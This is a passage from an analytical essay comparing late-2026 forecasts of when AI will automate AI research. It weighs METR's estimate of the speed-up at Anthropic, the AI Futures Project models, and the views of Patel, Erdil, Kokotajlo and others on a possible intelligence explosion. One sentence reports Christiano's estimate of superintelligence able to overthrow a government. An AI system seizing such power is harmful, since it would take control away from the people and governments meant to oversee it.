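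METR's report on Anthropic then implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In the August model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure, which changed the median date for a superhuman researcher to February 2027.

The February date deserves little weight, because at most one simulation in 25 was kept and all of those came from a model that had just made a bad prediction. Some may match the speed-up of 1.7 only because an extreme value for one quantity offsets an error in another. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out further acceleration, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.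 These are more believable, though several use Anthropic's own reports of how much its staff gain from AI.

### The November debate

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

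Patel's argument relies on progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 2026. They solved it by working persistently and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, without inventing new fields. Patel thinks this matters even more for AI research, because companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory. As an example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier using ideas already available.

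The comparison leaves out how much compute it takes to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but some of the most valuable training methods only prove useful in large runs. Patel's forecast therefore depends on experimental compute being a weak bottleneck, and the evidence on that is poor. The forecast doesn't depend on today's models being good at office work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that they lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in most jobs.

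Cotra pointed out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nothing slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

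Ege Erdil, first author on the estimates of returns in software and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent (his own phrase was "10-20%"), while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. Both attribute the difference mainly to the software loop. Erdil doesn't think the evidence shows that better AI, working with a fixed pool of chips and real-world data, could keep improving itself through many factors of ten.

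Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is compatible with a 20 percent chance of an explosion by 2029, though the two events aren't identical. Both numbers make sense if either the software loop accelerates soon and automation follows quickly, or it doesn't and automation takes decades. The median then falls somewhere between these cases and describes neither. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that forecast errors grow so fast under exponential or faster growth that a median may be of little use for decisions.

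In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

If they are right about slow adoption, it would weaken the revenue loop most, because that loop depends on customers reorganising their work and paying for more AI. The software loop needs only a few companies to adopt AI, and those companies are already adopting it. The point about open-ended tasks is a bigger problem for the software loop, because choosing what to research is an open-ended task.

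| Forecast | Event and estimate | Link that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experts, August 2025 | Threefold acceleration before 2029: 20% | Faster gains from algorithms, mainly post-training |
| METR's superforecasters, August 2025 | The same: 8% | Doubt that AI will match human researchers in time |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Over three years of progress in one, after full automation: 60% | Returns to research |
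| Clark, 2026 | AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028: 60% | Automation of research |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027: likely | Anthropic's measured speed-up continuing |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 | Cheap experiments and checkable results |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029: 20%; full automation: median 2040 | Weak returns with fixed chips and data |
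| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026 | Institutions set the pace of AI's effects | Slow adoption |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of what AI could do in mathematics and coding have mostly been too cautious. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take more than twenty years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three years.

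People who follow AI much more closely have also underestimated its progress, but by less. Cotra published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence the following month that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models' time horizon on easily checked software tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's tests, while its author had expected it to be about four times as long.

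Other forecasts have overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments that models would have a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which they did not. The time horizon was doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days, but without the very large jumps those arguments had suggested. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

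Anthropic has predicted that AI will be more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true. With a few months left, Anthropic's prediction looks right about much of mathematics but premature about work in general, given that models have failed on Epoch AI's own tasks.

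*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario with the most detailed record, described AI automating its own research during 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, though their median forecasts were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August the group put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

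Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' estimate, the boost that AI gave to research was only 17 percent of what the scenario had called for by then. One of the authors replied that AI revenue had since exceeded the prediction. After METR's report came out, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the research boost was five months ahead of the scenario. This boost is the measure that matters for the software loop, and estimates of it went from behind the scenario to ahead of it within nine months, largely because of one new estimate.

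The group's forecast dates have also changed. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group had in April, mostly because of changes to the model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Brendan Halstead gave automated coding a 60 percent chance by January 2030. By November, he expected a harder milestone, automated research, in 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but shifts this large within three months suggest that any of these dates could move by years again.

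### Shared sources, selection and interests

The November forecasts are not fully independent, because several rely on the same METR report. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest single source, Cotra's extrapolation starts from it, and Patel offers it as his first evidence. The report covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high, all these forecasts are too early.

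Models share parts too. Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February, predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032, but he built it from the AI Futures Model. Forecasters also help to assess one another's forecasts. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest together reviewed the results of a 2025 forecasting survey that AI Digest had organised.

Selection probably makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. People are more likely to write about a forecast that has just moved by five years than one that hasn't changed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the November changes of mind but also includes a section on the sceptics. METR chose its experts partly for their experience in forecasting AI, which favours people who already took rapid progress seriously.

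Most of the forecasters also have something at stake. Clark describes himself as both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people behind them, and Anthropic's value depends on what investors expect its models to do. Erdil works for a competitor. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause, and predicting a near date makes the case for a pause more urgent. It isn't obvious how these interests affect the forecasts, since a company that predicts an intelligence explosion attracts regulators as well as investors.

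### What a forecast adds

Estimating a date from the elasticities, chip counts and trials requires judgement about how much weight to give a staff survey against a randomised trial, or whether a bottleneck that hasn't appeared yet will. A forecast records that judgement as a number that other people can later check. Employees of AI companies may also know things they can't publish, so their forecasts may add some evidence. Otherwise, forecasts are judgements about the same evidence, so the forecasts of ten people who have read the same METR report shouldn't count as ten independent observations.

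Forecasts are most useful here when they identify what would settle a disagreement. One such test, from METR's pilot, is month-long research projects, which laboratories could run now. In their debate, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.
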